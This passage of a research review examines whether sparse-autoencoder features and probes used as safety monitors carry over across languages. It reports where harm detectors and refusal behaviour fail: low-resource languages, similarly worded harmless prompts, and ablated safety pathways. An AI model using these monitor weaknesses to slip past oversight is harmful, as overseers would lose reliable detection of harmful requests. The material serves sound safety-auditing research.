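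Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) also reports an advantage for SAE features, in detecting names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, trained probes on synthetic English and Japanese data and tested them on real messages. Probes on SAE features lost much less accuracy on the real messages than probes on full activations, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

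On data like the training set, SAE probes did better than plain ones in Japanese and in a mixture of Japanese and English, but not in English alone. Goodfire suggests that its dictionary may have done well because it was only eight times as wide as the activation, which should mean less feature splitting. But the dictionary in the Japanese test was 32 times as wide as the activation and still had this advantage, so width can't be the whole explanation. That test also used a different version of the model. Both companies had an interest in a positive result. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes on one measure and better on another.

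A plain probe is therefore a necessary baseline, but it isn't always the better choice. The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why features did better than probes in two of them and worse in Smith and colleagues' experiment. Both methods can also fail on data from a new source, since the formatting instructions caused errors in both of Bricken and colleagues' classifiers.

An auditor worried about a split would learn most by training a single feature, a group of features and a plain probe on the same examples from one source, then testing all three on parallel inputs from other sources. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable design for 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. All altered versions of a prompt stay in the same part of the data as the original, so no version of a test prompt appears in training. The classifier learns only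 from unaltered prompts, and its alarm threshold is set so that at most 5 per cent of unaltered harmless prompts trigger it. Because the threshold is fixed, any rise in missed harmful prompts or false alarms on the altered versions directly measures how much the monitor depends on the source.

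## Do features for harm and refusal carry over between languages?

Karne's miss rates for ordinary topics may not apply to features for harm and refusal, because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and do most of that training in English. One study compares these features in eight languages at every layer. Most of the other evidence comes from full activations or individual neurons. This evidence helps show whether a concept fails to carry over in the model itself or only in the autoencoder's dictionary.

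### Safety features in eight languages

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They took English questions about potentially harmful uses of technology, machine-translated them into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, and had each model answer them. Three other language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. For Llama and Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own BatchTopK SAEs, and about a third of the training text came from chats. For Gemma, they used public SAEs trained on the base model.

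For each language and layer, they scored every feature at the prompt's last token by its mutual information with the verdict, which measures how much the feature's strength reveals about whether the answer will be harmful. They kept the five highest-scoring features that were stronger before harmful answers ("harm features") and the five highest-scoring that were stronger before harmless ones ("harmless features"). A harm feature in this study predicts that the model is about to give a harmful answer. It doesn't show that the model recognizes a harmful request, because all the questions were potentially harmful.

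The features predicted the answer best in late layers. Both kinds peaked in the last third of the network in all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma, and in five languages in Llama. Overlap between languages followed a different pattern. Two lists of five features have a Jaccard overlap of 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.43 if they share three. In early layers, overlap did not exceed 0.10 for any pair of languages in any model. It rose in the middle layers, reaching 0.43 for German and Chinese harmless features in Gemma. In late layers, it generally fell again in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it was highest there, reaching 0.60 for Indonesian and Vietnamese harmless features.

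English shared the fewest features with other languages. In late layers, its overlap with any other language was at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. An auditor who found the five best English features would therefore have found at most about one of the five best for another language.

These values are low partly because the lists are short. A feature that ranks fourth in English and seventh in Hindi counts as unshared, although it may be useful in both. Comparing two samples of English questions would show how much of the difference is noise in the ranking. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also conclude that refusal carries over between languages less easily than harm detection. However, their overlaps for Llama and Qwen suggest the opposite, since the harmless features are shared more.

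*Qwen-Scope* reports better transfer between languages for toxicity features. They overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and enough that features found in English were useful in other languages. Much of the difference between the two studies' results may arise because toxicity is a property of the text a model reads, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar's features predict what the model will do next.

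### Entanglement with language identity

Upadhyaya and Sikdar call safety and language "entangled" if safety features point in similar directions to features that mark the language. To measure this, they also selected, for each language, the five features that best distinguish it from the other seven. They took the highest cosine between each safety feature's direction and those of the five language features, then averaged the results. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, like Llama's, the best match among five random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.02.

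In late layers, the average cosine similarity between harm features and their closest language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. Very few features were on both the harm list and the language list, so most of this similarity comes from different features with related directions. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen, which means that about a third of a harm feature's squared length lies along the closest Hindi feature. Such harm features resemble "elephant, in text", which combines a concept with its source.

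Another explanation, which the study did not test, is that late layers are already preparing the reply at the prompt's last token. If a model tends to refuse in English but comply in Hindi, a feature that predicts compliance will also predict Hindi.

The same measure adds little when it compares the safety features of two languages. Gemma's German and Chinese harmless features had an average cosine of 0.62, but three identical features out of five would already give 0.60. The other two therefore had almost nothing in common with their closest counterparts. Other pairs of languages show roughly the same pattern. So where the lists differ, the features point in very different directions. They may still represent the same concept, or they may represent different things.

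Entanglement also gave a rough indication of the side effects of changing features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar set the five Hindi harm features to zero at the layer where they were most informative:

| Model | Entanglement at that layer | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
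| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama's and Qwen's answers also contained much less Hindi, while Gemma still answered in Hindi. The judges counted incoherent answers as harmless, so incoherence may account for part of the improvement in Llama and Qwen.

In another experiment, replacing Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones in Qwen lowered the share of Vietnamese lines in the answers by 61 percentage points. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar instead chose features nearly at right angles to the language features, Qwen kept writing Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.0. Entanglement doesn't predict these shifts exactly, though. On a second set of harmful prompts, Llama's output language shifted more in Chinese than in Vietnamese, although Chinese was less entangled.

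### Recognizing harm and acting on it

If an English harm feature is inactive on a Hindi request, the model may not represent the harm, or the sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not capture it. The model's full activations don't depend on the dictionary, so they can help distinguish these cases.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the same three chat models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages (those with more than 1 per cent of the pages in a large web archive) and 43.9 per cent in low-resource languages (those with less than 0.1 per cent). They refused only about 10 per cent of harmless requests in low-resource languages. An automatic judge counted the refusals, and human checks showed that it tended to overcount them.

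Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, using the same difference of averages as for the refusal direction. A request's harmfulness score is the projection of its activation onto this direction. The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases, but harmful requests scored lower in these languages than in high-resource ones.

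Suppose harmful requests score 10 in English and 5 in Khmer, harmless ones score 2 in English and −1 in Khmer, and the model refuses anything above 6. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests in both languages, but the model refuses nothing in Khmer. Aziz and colleagues conclude that models often represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but fail to act on it.

They also tried to repair the failure without retraining the models. They trained a classifier on high-resource activations and calibrated it for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. If the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, and otherwise they removed it. In low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent.

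In Qwen, about two thirds of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model answered even with the direction added. In Gemma, 94 per cent were requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, which looks more like a failure to detect harm.

Adding a harmfulness direction could make a model refuse whether it had recognized the harm but failed to act on it or had never recognized it, so the repair doesn't show which failure is more common. The main evidence for an action failure is therefore how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests.

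### Harmless requests that look harmful

That separation depends on which harmless requests the test includes. Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions from a general collection, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) compares this kind of easy test with a hard one based on XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about ending a computer program may use the same verb as a question about violence.

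They trained linear probes on English activations from the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B and tested them in nine other languages. The table averages their AUROC values:

| Languages | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish, French, Mandarin | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.989 | 0.713 |

On the hard test, the value for Amharic was 0.561, hardly better than guessing. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, gave similar results, with an average of 0.706 for the last group.

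Poor translation could explain some of this drop, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUROC fell by 0.21 for Telugu, 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese. Generally poor translation is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, a single mistranslated word can make a harmless request harmful while barely changing the average score.

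Tokenization may also contribute, since Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. After Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and token counts, the link between a language's resources and the drop was no longer statistically significant. They had only nine languages, too few to separate these influences.

The easy and hard tests also use different harmful requests, so the change in harmless requests may not cause the whole drop. The method section describes both halves of XSTest as safe requests, which would make the hard test meaningless, but this is probably a slip because the prompt counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

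Balani and Panda found that a harmfulness probe trained on English stops working in low-resource languages. They conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades. Their result doesn't show this, because the model could represent the same distinction in another direction in Telugu, and a probe trained on Telugu might find it. They also read Qwen's activations at layer 23 of 28, which worked best for English. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found little overlap between English safety features and those of other languages in this model's late layers.

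Both studies could be right about what they measured. In Swahili, a model may distinguish a request about weapons from one about recipes, but not a harmful question from a harmless one with similar wording. The easy distinction should be enough to refuse a plainly harmful request, so weak results on the hard test don't fully explain why models answer such requests.

### Different directions and shared pathways

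Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report a more severe failure in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language, Oppong and colleagues also took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If r is this difference in English and s is the difference in another language, the retained share of the English signal is

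retained share = (s · r)/(r · r)

If r has a length of 10, s has a length of 6 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, their dot product is 30 and the retained share is 30/100, or 30 per cent. The share falls when the difference s is smaller or points in a different direction from r.

At layer 16 of three models, the literal translations retained less than 10 per cent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. Half of the values were slightly negative.

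Within each language, the differences for literal and culturally adapted prompts were almost parallel, with cosines of at least 0.95. Such high cosines are unsurprising, because both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts and the two sets of harmful prompts closely match. The result could mean that each language has its own harm direction, which would be a source split in the model itself, but the directions may also reflect differences in topic or style.

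A low retained share can occur alongside the good separation that Aziz and colleagues found, because AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores relative to their spread. If scores vary little, a small gap is enough. A negative share is harder to reconcile with good separation, because it means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. In Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a negative share for Amharic, while Aziz and colleagues' scores still separated requests better than chance. The two studies used different prompts. Aziz and colleagues also combined ten languages and chose the most effective layer for each model, whereas Oppong and colleagues used an English direction.

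Poor comprehension may also distort the measurements, especially in Amharic, which the models' tokenizers break into many pieces. But it can't explain every failure. Native speakers found a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, so it had evidently understood the request well enough to answer.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that languages share part of the process that leads to refusal. They looked for neurons that contribute to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons tended to be active together on harmful requests or if changing one affected the other. They call these links safety pathways.

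Researchers tested the pathways that English shares with other languages by setting the neurons in those pathways to their average activity on harmless inputs. The share of harmful requests answered in one set rose from 33 to 92 per cent for Qwen3 8B and from 31 to 53 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the same number of random pathways had almost no effect. Models also tended to refuse more reliably in languages that shared more pathways with English.

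These results are consistent with an action failure, in which a pathway to refusal exists but requests in some languages don't reliably activate it. They don't show why, since either a weak or a poorly calibrated representation of harm could fail to activate a shared pathway. The pathways also consist of neurons, so languages could share them without an SAE finding shared features.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters associated with English safety pathways, less than 1 per cent of the total, on harmful requests and refusals in several languages. In Gemma 2 9B, this made refusals more reliable even in languages left out of the training. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests answered in those languages fell from 10.1 to 3.9 per cent.

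The choice of pathways mattered less in Llama. Training the selected pathways cut the share of harmful requests answered on another benchmark from 20.9 to 0.9 per cent, but training random pathways of the same size cut it to 1.6 per cent. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples.

### Classifiers built from features

A classifier can combine many features, so it may work across languages even if no single feature does. In an early example from 2024, Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers for dangerous biology prompts did better on translated and encoded text when they were based on features instead of full activations. When a harmless question that a student might ask about pneumonia contained text-message spellings, the classifier based on full activations changed its classification, while the one based on features still classified the question as harmless.

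Taking each feature's highest strength over the whole prompt gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features as using only the last token. This worked better on artificial prompts, including the translated ones, but worse on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have overfitted the artificial data. They also found that the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct was about as useful for classification as the features, so the SAE had evidently left out some information about harm or represented it too weakly.

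Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested classifiers for toxic text in five languages, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens, then recorded only whether the total was above 1. Classifiers trained on English worked in other languages, but their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, was 15 to 20 per cent lower than that of classifiers trained on the language itself. Translating the texts into English first did not help.

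The features may have carried over despite this loss. F1 depends on the classifier's threshold, so a downward shift in scores like the one Aziz and colleagues found would lower it even if toxic texts still scored higher than others. AUROC, which Bricken and colleagues used, wouldn't change. Gallifant and colleagues also found that features did better than full activations at their best, but they read features from every token and full activations only from the last one. The advantage may come partly from reading more of the text.

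Gallifant and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on images, using PaliGemma 2, a Gemma-based model that accepts pictures, and an SAE trained on text. Classifiers trained on the image data could use the SAE's features to recognize flowers, Indian dishes and everyday objects. This shows that text features carry some information about pictures, but not that a classifier trained on text would work on them. The test also included no harmful content. A closer equivalent of the language tests would be to train a harm classifier on written descriptions and apply it unchanged to matching pictures and to harmless pictures that look similar.

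### How an auditor can tell the cases apart

An auditor can separate most of these explanations by training two probes on full activations, one on English and one on the language in question. Both need harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording. The auditor then tests both probes on new requests in the second language:

| English probe | Probe for the other language | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
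|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model represents harm in a shared direction | Use a probe, or improve the dictionary if its features fail |
| Fails | Works | The model represents harm in a different direction | Use a probe or features found in that language |
| Fails | Fails | The model represents harm weakly at that layer | Check other layers, then train the model further or add an outside safeguard |

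If the first probe works only after the auditor adjusts its threshold, the scores have shifted, and a few examples in that language may be enough to recalibrate the probe. If both probes work but the model still answers harmful requests, a better dictionary would help the auditor detect the failure but wouldn't prevent it. In that case, the model needs more refusal training or an intervention like the one Aziz and colleagues tested.

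When neither probe works at any layer, a better dictionary has little to recover. Training the model to refuse more often could make it reject harmless requests, since it can't reliably tell them from harmful ones. A separate classifier that handles the language better, or people who speak it, could check requests and answers instead. Native speakers are also the best source of test prompts, because a translation can lose the word that makes a request harmful or harmless.
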